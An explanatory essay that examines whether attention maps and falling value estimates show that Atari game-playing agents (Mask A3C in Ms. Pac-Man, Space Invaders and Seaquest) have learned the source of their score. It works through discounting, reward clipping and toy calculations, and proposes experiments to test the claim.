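# Attention maps, value estimates and whether a game-playing agent has learned the source of its score

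## How a game agent predicts reward, and what an attention map is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. For more than a decade, researchers have tested these methods on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. They usually use the Arcade Learning Environment, software that connects an agent to an emulator of the console. The agent receives the screen image and chooses a joystick position. Strong agents outscore people at many of the games.

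An agent that gets a high score by clearing a maze of cookies may have learned that cookies earn points, or it may rely on something else that tends to go along with them. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, but two things we can get from the agent might help: its prediction of future reward, and a picture of which parts of the screen matter to its network. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues used both in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and concluded that their agents had recognised the source of the score in Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Seaquest.

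### The three games

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating small pellets (which Itaya and colleagues call cookies) and avoiding ghosts. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists 10 points for a cookie and 50 for a power pellet. A power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue and edible. During that time, the first ghost eaten is worth 200 points, the second 400, the third 800 and the fourth 1,600. The player loses a life by touching a ghost at any other time. Once the maze is empty, the next level begins with a full set of cookies.

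In Space Invaders, the player controls a cannon at the bottom of the screen, behind defensive walls, with rows of invaders above. Shooting an invader earns points, and shooting a ship that occasionally crosses the top of the screen earns more. The player loses a life when enemy fire hits the cannon. When the last invader is shot, a new formation appears. In both games, then, more points become available just when the screen is emptiest.

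In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shooting fish and enemies and rescuing divers, and the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out.

### Reward, return and the value estimate

An Atari agent typically repeats each action for four frames, so at 60 frames a second it makes 15 decisions a second. At each decision the agent has a state, s, which here means the recent screen images. Its policy turns the state into a probability for each possible action. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a single number that is usually zero.

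The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

r0 + γ r1 + γ² r2 + ...

Here r0 is the reward that follows the present decision, r1 the one after that, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Nobody knows the return in advance, since it depends on how the game goes. What an agent can learn is its average:

V(s) = E[r0 + γ r1 + γ² r2 + ...]

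The E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways the game might continue from state s if the agent keeps following its current policy. V therefore depends on both the screen and the agent's policy. The same maze with the same cookies has a higher value for an agent that dodges ghosts than for one that walks into them. The network's output is an estimate of this average and can be wrong.

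Even a discount factor (γ) close to 1 greatly reduces the weight of distant rewards, because the weight shrinks with every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example in which γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

| Decisions ahead | Seconds of play | Weight of a reward at γ = 0.99 |
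|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 33 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 0.00004 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred decisions away count for almost nothing in the agent's value estimate. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for this γ. According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), most Atari agents use this value because higher ones used to make learning unstable on some games. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) call such agents "fairly myopic" and estimate that they optimise only what happens within a dozen or so seconds.

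Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 on every fifth decision, starting now, and continues indefinitely. The discounted sum is about 20. If the same rewards arrive only on every twentieth decision, the sum is about 5.5. The supply of reward is endless in both cases, so V at this discount mostly measures how fast reward arrives over the next several seconds, not how much the game still has to offer.

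The agent's value estimate does not predict the published score either. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that papers report the undiscounted total for a whole episode, whereas most agents optimise a different objective.

### How training corrects the prediction

The agents use an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value estimate, which is used during training to judge whether things went better or worse than expected. The relevant version is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A3C typically uses a single network that processes the screen image and splits at the very end into two outputs, the action probabilities and V(s). On Atari, they ran sixteen copies of the agent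 in parallel, each playing its own copy of the game and all updating one shared set of network weights.

Each copy plays five decisions and then stops to compare. Say the critic's output was 8 at the start of the stretch. The five rewards were 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and at the end of the stretch the critic's output is again 8. The discounted rewards come to 0.99 + 0.96, or 1.95. The forecast for everything after that, discounted by five steps, adds 7.61. Together that is 9.56, against the 8 that the critic had predicted. Training now does two things with the difference of 1.56:

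- it nudges the value output for the starting state upwards, towards 9.56;
- it nudges the policy so that the action just taken becomes more likely in that state.

If the sum had been below 8, both adjustments would have been in the opposite direction. If the episode ends during the stretch, the forecast for the rest is zero.

The critic's training target partly consists of its own estimate for a later state, so a reward can affect the estimates for states well before it. Over many rounds of play, the estimates rise first for the states just before the reward, then for the states before those. Mnih and colleagues use stretches of several steps so that a single reward affects the estimates for several earlier states at once.

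The network receives images and a stream of numbers, and training adjusts its weights until its forecasts fit the numbers. The training data doesn't label the objects in the images, so the network can use any image feature that improves its forecasts.

### Points on the screen and reward in training

The reward starts out as the change in the game's score after each action, but the size of scores varies widely between games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports top scores for Atari games ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. A learning rate that suits one of these games would make training fail on the other.

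The standard remedy is reward clipping, which limits each reward to between −1 and 1. The practice goes back at least to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1, and acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating four ghosts on one power pellet earns 3,000 points and eating four cookies earns 40, but after clipping, each gives a total reward of 4. The agent therefore learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

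Clipping rewards can change how an agent plays. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared agents trained with clipped rewards to agents that received the full rewards and used a method that rescales the learning targets during training. (These agents estimated a value for each action instead of one for the state, but the issue is the same.) In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than cookies, while the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, a shooting game, the unclipped agent rushed for the valuable mothership, but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more points. A careful researcher may still choose to clip rewards, but then the object worth the most points on the screen may not be the one the agent values most.

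Researchers also adjust the reward in other ways. *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies* (2017) added penalties that the game doesn't have, subtracting 1 point for every step and 500 for running into a dangerous ghost, and quadrupled the game's reward for eating an edible ghost.

Many training set-ups treat the loss of a life as the end of the episode, so the target contains no reward beyond it. Losing a life then matters even if it deducts no points, because the agent forfeits the reward it would otherwise have collected. *Observe and Look Further* notes that this makes agents averse to risk. Whether a given agent was trained this way depends on the software and its settings. Castro found the option off by default in two popular libraries and on in two others, and showed that it can change performance considerably.

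A value estimate forecasts reward in the form the agent received during training, after any clipping or reshaping. Itaya and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.99 but do not state whether they clipped the rewards.

### Three ways of making a map

A map of the screen is supposed to show which parts of the image matter to the network. Three ways of making one are common, and they measure different things. Two of them work on a finished network, from outside, and produce a saliency map. The last is part of the network and produces an attention map. (The literature is loose with these words, and often describes what an agent "attends to" on the strength of a saliency map.)

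A **gradient map** uses calculus to show, for each pixel, how fast an output such as V would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Pixels with a high rate of change appear bright on the map. The calculation takes little compute and has an exact meaning. However, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) explain in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the small changes it considers need not correspond to anything that could happen in the game. The change that would raise V fastest may be a faint speckle across the whole image, and the resulting maps are often hard to interpret.

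**Perturbation.** Instead of computing a rate, one can damage a patch of the image and watch the output. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small round region, run the network again, and record

S = ½ (V(original image) − V(blurred image))²

They repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, and the scores together make the map for the value estimate. For the policy, they do the same with the numbers the network computes for each action just before it turns them into probabilities. Blurring a patch mostly removes information. In Pong, for example, the ball is still roughly there, but its position becomes uncertain. Painting the patch grey would be simpler, but it would add a new object with edges and a colour, and the network may react to that object.

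Because the score squares the change in the estimate, a bright patch shows that blurring it moved the estimate, but not whether the estimate went up or down. The blur also affects only the newest frame. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied have a memory, and the map does not show the effect of anything the network has carried over from earlier frames.

**Built-in attention.** Here the designer adds a component to the network before training. In the design of Itaya and colleagues, the early layers turn the screen image into a grid of features, F. A small extra layer then computes a weight for each cell of the grid, and a squashing function keeps every weight between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the features by these weights, M, before it computes its output:

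F′ = F · M

A weight close to 0 keeps most of the features at that location out of the output, while a weight close to 1 lets them through almost unchanged. The network learns these weights from the same rewards as the rest of its parameters. Drawing them over the screen gives the attention map, called mask-attention in this design. The map requires no extra computation because the network already computes the weights to play, but it exists only for networks built this way.

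Any of these methods can produce separate maps for the policy and the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions that mattered most to the policy were generally very different from those that mattered most to the value estimate. This is not surprising, since the policy selects the next move while the value estimate predicts the total reward over the next several seconds.

The discount factor also affects the maps. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compared the saliency maps of Atari agents trained with different values of γ. At higher values, the maps included objects that matter only in the longer run. In Seaquest, agents trained at 0.99 or 0.9999 attended to the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen. An agent trained at 0.9 had an effective horizon of only ten decisions, which is well under a second of play, but it scored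 15% higher than the one trained at 0.99.

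## The original observation in three Atari games

Itaya and colleagues wanted people to be able to inspect an Atari agent's decisions, so they built Mask A3C, an A3C agent with two attention maps, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. They added the value map because, they argued, the policy map covers only the current choice of action, whereas the value estimate covers future play and so reveals more about strategy.

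### Inside the network

The network receives a greyscale image of the screen, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Three convolutional layers process it first. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over an image and records how well each filter matches at each location. Its output is a grid laid out like the screen, with one number per filter in each cell. The three layers in Mask A3C have 32, 32 and 64 filters.

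A still image doesn't show which way a ghost is moving, so the next layer is recurrent, meaning that its output also depends on earlier frames. Agents of this kind often use an LSTM (long short-term memory) for this layer. An LSTM discards the layout of the grid, which is needed to draw an attention map over the screen, so Itaya and colleagues used a ConvLSTM, a variant that keeps the layout.

The network then splits into a policy branch and a value branch. Each branch runs one more convolution to produce its own features, F, with 32 numbers per cell, and each computes its own mask, M. The mask comes from a convolution with a single 1×1 filter followed by a sigmoid, the squashing function mentioned earlier. For the cell in row i and column j, the weight is

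M_ij = σ(w · f_ij + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here f_ij is the list of features at that cell, and w and b are learned numbers shared by all cells. The sigmoid turns 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12. Because the filter is 1×1, the weight at a cell depends only on that cell's features, although those features already summarise a patch of the screen and some of its recent history.

In the product F′ = F · M, one weight scales all 32 numbers in a cell. A final layer turns the result into the output. In the value branch this layer has a single unit, which adds up the masked features using learned weights u and a constant c:

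V = c + Σ M_ij (u_ij · F_ij)

The sum runs over all cells. M is never negative, but the term in brackets can be. A cell with a mask weight of 0.9 raises V by 1.8 when the bracket equals 2, lowers V by 1.8 when the bracket equals −2, and hardly changes V when the bracket is near zero. A bright area on the value mask therefore shows that the network let those features through, but not whether they raised the prediction.

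Itaya and colleagues ran 35 copies of the agent in parallel for a total of 100 million steps. They compared the full design with a plain A3C agent and with two versions that had a mask in only one branch. For each version, they reported the best of five training runs. The table gives the average game score over 100 episodes.

| Agent | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 248 | 142 | 83 |
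| No mask | 4,573 | 18,532 | 2,728 |
| Policy mask only | 4,834 | 19,103 | 2,784 |
| Value mask only | 4,045 | 18,538 | 2,786 |
| Both masks | 5,314 | 19,213 | 6,702 |

All four trained agents score far higher than random play, so they have certainly learned something about earning points. The large difference in Seaquest arises because only the agent with both masks learned to surface for oxygen. Itaya and colleagues credit the masks, which can emphasise the oxygen gauge at the bottom of the screen, but they report only the best run of each version, so the difference could also be due to a lucky run.

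### Two moments in each game

For each of the three games, Itaya and colleagues plotted the value estimate over a stretch of play and marked two moments on the curve, Point 1 and Point 2. They showed the value mask at both moments next to the curve.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the mask was bright over the entire screen at Point 1, the beginning of the game. By Point 2, the agent had eaten some of the cookies, the bright area had shrunk as they disappeared, and the value estimate was lower. They wrote that these results demonstrate that "the agent recognized the cookies as the score source".

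In Space Invaders, the mask at Point 1 was bright over all the invaders. At Point 2 there were fewer invaders, a smaller bright area and a lower value estimate. In Seaquest, the mask covered the whole oxygen gauge at Point 1, when the tank was full, and less of it at Point 2, when oxygen was low and the value estimate had again fallen. The paper states its conclusions about the invaders and the oxygen in the same words as its conclusion about the cookies.

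In one sequence from Ms. Pac-Man, the policy mask was bright around Pac-Man, then over the remaining cookies, which Pac-Man then moved to and ate. In Space Invaders, it was bright over invaders that the cannon was about to shoot. In Seaquest, it was bright over the oxygen gauge when oxygen was low and the agent was steering upwards, but no longer bright there once the tank was full. The value mask, by contrast, marked the gauge most fully when there was plenty of oxygen.

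This is thin evidence for a general claim about what an agent has learned. It consists of two moments from one stretch of play per game. Itaya and colleagues don't explain how they picked the moments, and they give no figure for how closely the value estimate followed the number of cookies over one or many episodes. An appendix adds sequences of masks for six games, also without measurements. The plain A3C agent produces a value estimate too, so they could easily have checked whether it fell in the same way, but they compare the agents only by score. They also don't include an agent for which cookies were worth nothing.

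Besides the number of cookies, the two screens also differ in where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and in how much time has passed. A pair of pictures can show that a pattern occurs, which is a reasonable basis for a hypothesis, but "demonstrate" is too strong a word for it.

### The argument in steps

Itaya and colleagues go directly from the observation to the conclusion. With the missing steps filled in, the argument for Ms. Pac-Man goes roughly like this:

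1. The value estimate is a prediction of future reward.
2. Between Point 1 and Point 2, cookies disappeared from the screen.
3. Over the same period, the value estimate fell.
4. Over the same period, the bright area of the value mask shrank along with the cookies.
5. The value mask shows which parts of the screen the value estimate is based on.
6. If a prediction of reward is based on an object, and falls as the object disappears, then the agent has recognised the object as a source of reward.
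7. Therefore the agent recognised the cookies as the score source.

The two observations make a better argument together than either would alone. The value estimate could fall for many reasons, and the mask is supposed to link the fall to the cookies. The shrinking mask doesn't show whether the agent expects more or fewer points, which is what the falling estimate is supposed to add. The combination will seem natural to anyone who already knows that cookies are worth points.

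But the two observations can occur together without being connected. By the formula for V, the estimate could fall because of features near the ghosts while the mask darkens over empty corridors whose features contributed almost nothing to it. Ruling this out would require knowing how much each cell contributed to V at both moments, and the mask is only one factor in that contribution.

Itaya and colleagues describe the value mask more loosely than step 5 does, as showing "the area that represents the property of the game". They tested the policy mask by inverting it, which made the scores collapse, but they did not test the value mask this way.

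Itaya and colleagues' own results in Beamrider, another shooting game, are also a reason not to assume that a bright area on the map is a source of score, since an object can be bright because it is dangerous. Beamrider has enemies that the player should destroy and similar-looking enemies that the player must avoid. Itaya and colleagues report that the mask highlighted the enemies but wasn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, and they use this to explain why the masks didn't raise the score in that game.

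Step 6 does most of the work, and the paper never states it. Whether it is true depends on what "recognised" means.

### What "recognised" could mean

There are at least three things one might mean by saying that the agent has recognised cookies as the source of its score:

1. **Dependence:** the value estimate depends on the cookies.
2. **Payment:** the value estimate depends on the cookies because they pay.
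3. **Pursuit:** the agent goes after the cookies.

**Dependence** is the most modest claim. It means that V would change if we changed only the cookies. We can test this by painting the cookies out of a screen, running the network on both versions and comparing the two values of V. As a control, we could also paint out something else of about the same size, in case the network reacts to any missing pixels. Since the ConvLSTM carries information over from earlier frames, the cookies should be missing from a run of frames, not just the latest one.

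We can also change the game. *HackAtari* (2024) provides modified versions of Atari games, including a Seaquest in which the oxygen bar always stays full and another without enemies. If we ran the trained agent in the version with the full bar and its value estimate still drifted down during every dive, an emptying bar couldn't be what lowered it.

We can't learn this from ordinary play, because oxygen in Seaquest runs down at a constant rate. The length of the bar and the time since the submarine last surfaced therefore give much the same information, and a network with a memory could use either. Itaya and colleagues ran roughly the right kind of experiment, adding a fish or a full oxygen gauge to the image, but they looked at the masks and the agent's behaviour and did not report any change in V.

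"Score source" seems closer to meaning something that gives points than something that affects the value estimate, and the two can differ. In the rules that *HackAtari* gives for Seaquest, the player scores by retrieving divers and destroying enemy submarines and sharks. Oxygen limits how long the submarine can stay down to do these things. A value estimate could depend heavily on the oxygen gauge for that reason alone.

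The significance of the air gauge also depends on the rest of the game situation. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that surfacing refills the air if the submarine has collected a diver and costs a life if it hasn't, a difference that takes up only a few pixels on the screen.

Yet Itaya and colleagues call the oxygen a score source in the same way as the cookies. They use the phrase more narrowly when they discuss Fishing Derby, where they call the fish "score sources" and mean that catching one earns points. In that sense, the conclusion about oxygen looks wrong. The conclusion is fine if the phrase covers anything that affects how much the agent will score, but then dangerous ghosts are score sources too.

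Editing the screen wouldn't show whether a network has learned that cookies give points. If we deleted cookies from the image, the value estimate of a network that had learned this would fall. But so would the estimate of a network that uses the number of cookies left to judge how far the level has progressed, and has learned that things tend to go badly late in a level.

If the network depends on cookies because they give points, it wouldn't have come to depend on them in this way had they given none during training. Testing this requires training agents with different rewards, for example with points for power pellets but not for cookies, and seeing whether the dependence moves to whatever gives points. Even then, we shouldn't expect the network to ignore cookies completely, because clearing the maze brings a new set of power pellets, so cookies would still have some bearing on future reward.

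To say that the agent pursues cookies is a claim about its behaviour. Mask A3C does not use the value estimate to choose actions after training, so deleting the value branch from the finished network would not change how the agent plays. The value estimate does influence which actions the policy comes to favour during training, but the trained policy might still follow a habitual route through the maze and eat whatever cookies happen to lie on it.

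The three frames in which the policy mask covers the remaining cookies and Pac-Man then eats them are more relevant to whether the agent pursues cookies than anything about the value estimate, but we would see the same thing from an agent following its usual route. To test for pursuit, we could leave a few cookies in places the agent doesn't normally visit at that stage of a level and see whether Pac-Man goes there. We would need to try many arrangements, since a habitual route will reach some of the cookies by luck.

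Conversely, an agent may chase cookies very effectively even though its value estimate barely changes as the maze empties, provided enough cookies are close by to keep it busy for the next several seconds.

### An earlier value curve from Seaquest

Researchers were comparing value curves with events on the screen well before 2021. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), includes a plot of the predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest. A DQN estimates a value for each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. The prediction jumps when an enemy appears at the left of the screen. The agent fires a torpedo, and the prediction peaks just as the torpedo is about to hit. After the enemy disappears, the prediction falls back to roughly where it started.

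This is still a single example that the researchers chose, but in some ways it is better evidence than the pairs of moments in the 2021 study. The whole sequence lasts at most two seconds of play, so slow changes, such as the oxygen tank draining, are unlikely to explain the result. The prediction also rises when the enemy arrives and falls when the enemy is gone, whereas each pair of moments in the 2021 study shows only a decline.

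The network's prediction jumped up when an enemy appeared. An enemy submarine or shark can destroy the player, so a network that had learned only about the danger should have lowered its prediction. The prediction also peaked when a prediction of reward should, because by then the hit was closer and more certain. This is consistent with the network having learned that shooting enemies earns reward, although nobody changed the enemy or the reward to check.

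The authors conclude only that the method can learn how value evolves over "a reasonably complex sequence of events". They do not say that the agent recognises the enemy as the source of its score, though their curve would have given them a better case for that claim.

### The oxygen gauge in a later agent

The same five researchers returned to Seaquest with a different kind of network. Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, built an agent around a transformer, a type of network that computes how much weight each part of its input should give to every other part. One half of the transformer, the encoder, produces the state value V(s). The other half, the decoder, produces an advantage A(s, a) for each action, which says how good that action is relative to the others. The agent combines them as

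Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

and takes the action with the highest Q. Since V(s) is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action comes out on top. Each half has its own attention maps, and the encoder's map is the counterpart of the value mask in the 2021 design. The discount factor was again 0.99, and this time the paper does state that training clipped rewards to between −1 and 1.

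In the Seaquest frames that Itaya and colleagues (2023) present, the encoder's map marked the fish throughout but the oxygen gauge only when oxygen was running out. They took this to mean that agents "correctly recognize the need to replenish oxygen". A comparison with the two masks from 2021 follows.

| Map | Gauge full | Oxygen low | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value mask, 2021 | Whole gauge marked | Less of the gauge marked | Agent recognised oxygen as the score source |
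| Policy mask, 2021 | Not marked | Marked | Agent recognises that oxygen is low and surfaces |
| Encoder map, 2023 | Not marked | Marked | Agent recognises the need to replenish oxygen |

The two value maps show opposite patterns, but they don't necessarily contradict each other, because they come from different networks, which may well use the gauge differently. In a transformer the attention weights add up to 1, so the gauge can only become brighter if something else becomes darker, while the sigmoid in Mask A3C sets each cell's weight separately. For the Seaquest agent, the group also trained the new network partly to reproduce the outputs of an older, already trained agent, with this influence fading to zero over the first half of training. Any of these differences could change the map.

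The problem with this interpretation is that the agent counts as having recognised oxygen whether the map marks a full gauge or ignores a full gauge and marks an empty one. The conclusion therefore rests on the researchers' prior knowledge that oxygen matters in Seaquest, rather than on the pattern on the map.

The result for Breakout is similar. The player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks and scores by destroying them. The 2023 encoder map marked the paddle as it hit the ball, and the part of the wall with the fewest blocks left. Itaya and colleagues explain that a hole lets the ball through to bounce along the top and destroy many blocks, and they conclude that the agent correctly recognises the hole's importance. This is a plausible account of good play, but they had also inferred recognition in Space Invaders, where the map faded in places where the targets were gone.

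In *Mask-Attention A3C*, a journal article on the original design, the group (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2024) added a robot manipulation task, a survey of users and a new term in the training objective. This term, the Mask-attention Loss, trains the network not to attend to regions that don't affect its decisions. Presumably the original masks were sometimes bright over such regions, or there would be little need for it. In the abstract, the group present the maps as a help in analysing an agent's decisions, and neither repeat nor withdraw the claim about score sources.

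### What would have counted against the claim

None of these papers states which result would have led the researchers to conclude that the agent had not recognised the source of its score. Such a result is surprisingly hard to find among the things they examined.

Even an agent that knows exactly what cookies are for could have a value estimate that stays level while the cookies disappear, as long as it can keep eating at the same rate. If the mask stayed bright over the whole screen, one could say that the agent was keeping track of the ghosts. And if the mask had grown brighter over the last few cookies, it would have been easy to say that the agent recognised how scarce they had become.

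The separate claims are easier to refute, which is an advantage. The dependence claim is false if deleting the cookies from the image doesn't change V, or changes it no more than deleting a piece of wall does. The payment claim is doubtful if an agent trained with cookies that earn no points shows the same decline in value and the same shrinking mask. The pursuit claim is false if, when the cookies are moved, Pac-Man keeps to its usual route and leaves them uneaten.

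The original plots also allowed a partial check. Itaya and colleagues marked each transition to a new level, when the screen fills up again, with a broken green line on their value curves. The value estimate should jump at that line if it simply followed the number of objects on the screen, but not if it followed the time since the start of the episode. They discuss the decline before the transition but not what happens at it.

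## What a falling value estimate can and cannot show

If training has worked, the value estimate must fall whenever less reward lies ahead, no matter which features of the screen the network uses to predict that reward. The fall is therefore mainly evidence that the critic predicts reward reasonably well, although Itaya and colleagues took it as a sign that the agent had connected cookies with points.

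Some arithmetic also gives the expected size and timing of the fall, which do not quite fit the explanation about cookies.

### Two hundred pellets in a corridor

Imagine a game much simpler than Ms. Pac-Man. The agent walks down a corridor that holds N pellets and eats one on every fifth decision, starting now. Each pellet gives a reward of 1. There are no ghosts, and nothing happens after the last pellet. The value is

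V = 1 + γ^5 + γ^10 + ... + γ^(5(N − 1))

This is a geometric series, so it simplifies to

V = (1 − γ^(5N)) / (1 − γ^5)

With the discount factor of 0.99 from the 2021 study, V can never exceed 20.4, however long the corridor is.

| Pellets left | Seconds of play left | V |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 33 | 20.3 |
| 50 | 17 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 7 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 |

While the first hundred pellets disappear, V drops by less than 1%, too little to see on a plotted curve. It reaches half its starting level only when about 14 pellets remain. So if a real value curve drops well before the end of a level, the number of pellets can't be the whole reason.

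One possible reason is that the remaining pellets are harder to reach. Suppose the agent has eaten a hundred pellets and the other hundred are spread out, so that it now eats one every ten decisions. V is then 10.5, about half of what it was, even though a hundred pellets are still on the screen.

Danger can have the same effect. If the pellets stay five decisions apart but a ghost gives the game a 1% chance of ending at each decision, a reward n decisions away is multiplied by 0.99^n for discounting and by 0.99^n again for the chance that the agent survives to collect it. V is again 10.5. In the original corridor, with no ghost and no gaps, V is 10.3 when 14 pellets are left. An estimate of about 10 could therefore mean that the corridor is nearly empty, that the pellets are far apart or that a ghost is close.

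The value curve also can't show why the estimate fell between Point 1 and Point 2 in Ms. Pac-Man. If it fell because the remaining cookies were scattered in distant corners, the network would have learned something fairly sophisticated about cookies. But ghosts closing in could produce the same fall, which would then have little to do with cookies.

A value estimate can even rise as the things that give points disappear. Zahavy and colleagues saw this in a DQN that played Breakout by first digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall of bricks. The estimate rose gradually as the agent cleared bricks from the tunnel and peaked when the tunnel was complete. This makes sense because the ball destroys bricks quickly once it is above the wall. A test that required the estimate to fall as bricks disappeared would have concluded that this agent had not recognised bricks as a source of score.

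### When the level refills

Unlike the corridor, Ms. Pac-Man continues after the last pellet. If a new set of 200 pellets appears as soon as the old set is gone, and this repeats forever, the agent always has another pellet coming in five decisions. An accurate critic's V then stays at 20.4 while the screen empties and refills.

Adding a pause between levels restores part of the fall in V. If the pause lasts 60 decisions, or four seconds, V is 20.3 with 100 pellets left, 17.0 with 20, 13.2 with five, and 11.2 when the corridor is empty. V then rises to 20.4 during the pause, while there is nothing on the screen to eat.

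This climb is gradual. When no reward arrives and the future is predictable, the value now equals γ times the value one decision later, so V grows by about 1% per decision. An accurate estimate therefore would not jump at a predictable refill. Itaya and colleagues marked each change of level with a broken green line. A smooth rise before the line would suggest that the network forecasts the refill, whereas a sudden jump at the line would suggest that the estimate depends on cookies being visible. The jump would be better evidence that the network uses the cookies, even though it would reflect a worse forecast.

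Not every set-up has a refill. In the Pacman game that Zahavy and colleagues describe, the episode ends once the agent has collected every pellet, so the value estimate should fall towards zero, as in the corridor.

### Three predictors, one curve

Go back to the corridor without a refill, starting with 200 pellets, and suppose that each pellet adds 10 points to a score displayed on the screen. Here are three ways to predict the return whenever the agent is about to eat a pellet:

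- The pellet reader counts the pellets that are left, N, and uses the formula above.
- The clock reader ignores the pellets. It counts the decisions since the start, t, and puts 1,000 − t in place of 5N.
- The score reader looks only at the displayed score, P, and puts 1,000 − P/2 in place of 5N.

After 180 pellets, N is 20, t is 900 and P is 1,800. All three predictors give an exponent of 100 and a value of 12.9. They also agree at every other pellet, so their falling curves are identical. Training on this corridor can't favour any of them, because none ever makes an error.

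Deleting all but the nearest five of the last 20 pellets lowers the pellet reader's estimate from 12.9 to 4.5. The clock reader's and score reader's estimates stay at 12.9, because neither the clock nor the score has changed.

The correct number depends on what we deleted. If we only painted over the pellets in the image and the game still awards points for them, the return is still 12.9 and the pellet reader is wrong. If we removed the pellets from the game, 4.5 is correct. Either way, the experiment shows whether the predictor uses the pellets, which we could not learn from any amount of ordinary play in this corridor.

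In a real game the three quantities diverge. If the agent spends 50 decisions dodging a ghost, the clock stands at 950 when 20 pellets are left, and the clock reader predicts a value of 8.1 when the true value is 12.9. Training would penalise an error of that size. The score reader stays accurate after delays but not after the agent eats ghosts, since four ghosts can add as many points as 300 pellets.

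This argument supports the conclusion that Itaya and colleagues drew. Over many varied games, counting cookies gives better forecasts than a clock or a score, so we should expect training to move a network some way towards counting them. The argument is weaker early in a level, because relying on the clock or score then loses almost no accuracy. With 120 pellets left, the same delay of 50 decisions makes the clock reader's estimate wrong by only 0.03. The argument rests on how training works and how much the games varied, and the falling curve adds no support to it.

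It also matters how much a trained agent's games still vary. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 states from their agents' play and mapped them so that states the network represented similarly lay close together. In Pacman, the clusters divided neatly by the number of pellets left and by the value estimate. This looks like what an agent that reads the pellets would produce.

However, the states in each cluster also shared Pac-Man's location and the pattern of the remaining pellets, and the agent collected the four bonus pellets in the corners in a fixed order and at very specific times. The researchers concluded that it had learned a policy based on location. For such an agent, the number of pellets, the time and the place change together, almost as they do in the corridor. The more routine an agent's play becomes, the less we can learn from it about which of these the network uses. This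 is a practical concern because researchers have found game agents that rely on a clock or on the displayed score.

The most valuable object in the game is a bonus box, which appears occasionally and briefly and is worth 100 times as much as an ordinary pellet. On the same map, states in which the box was visible had lower value estimates than others. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping, which makes the box worth no more than a pellet. Clipping explains why the box didn't raise the estimate much, but not why the estimate was lower. Perhaps the box tended to appear when many of the pellets were already gone.

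### Which future the estimate stands for

The discussion so far has covered which inputs the network's forecast depends on. The claim that the network has learned that cookies earn points also requires that the reward it forecasts comes from the cookies. Either condition can hold without the other. A network could use a clock to forecast reward from cookies, or use the number of cookies to forecast reward from ghosts.

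Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that we can't determine from values alone which future an agent expects. They worked with Q(s, a), the value of a single action, but note that the same reasoning applies to V(s).

Their proof consists of a small example. An agent makes two moves, each either up or down. The first move earns nothing. After going up, the agent earns 2 for going up again and 1 for going down. After going down, it earns 2 for going down again and 1 for going up. There is no discounting. Both first moves then have a value of 2, and so does the starting state:

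Q(start, up) = 0 + 2 = 2
Q(start, down) = 0 + 2 = 2

An agent that always goes up twice and an agent that always goes down twice are equally good, and both assign a value of 2 to the start, so we can't work out from that value which future the agent expects. For example, if the upper path has two cookies, the lower path has two edible ghosts, and each reward is clipped to 1, the value doesn't show whether the agent is about to eat cookies or ghosts.

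A value is a sum, and many different lists of rewards have the same sum, as in the three situations with a value of about 10. This problem arises even without two equally good options, which the example needs, though exact ties are probably rare in Ms. Pac-Man.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training could recover the expected future. This goes further than their proof, which covers only methods that use the values alone. A deep network also has hidden layers, which may contain information about the path ahead, and we can let the agent keep playing and see where it goes.

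Their reply to that last suggestion is that playing on shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what it learned to expect. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of stored experience. It learned to overestimate how often it would go bust when it took another card, so it stopped drawing early. A simulation of its future play would use the real odds and so would not show the mistaken expectation behind its caution.

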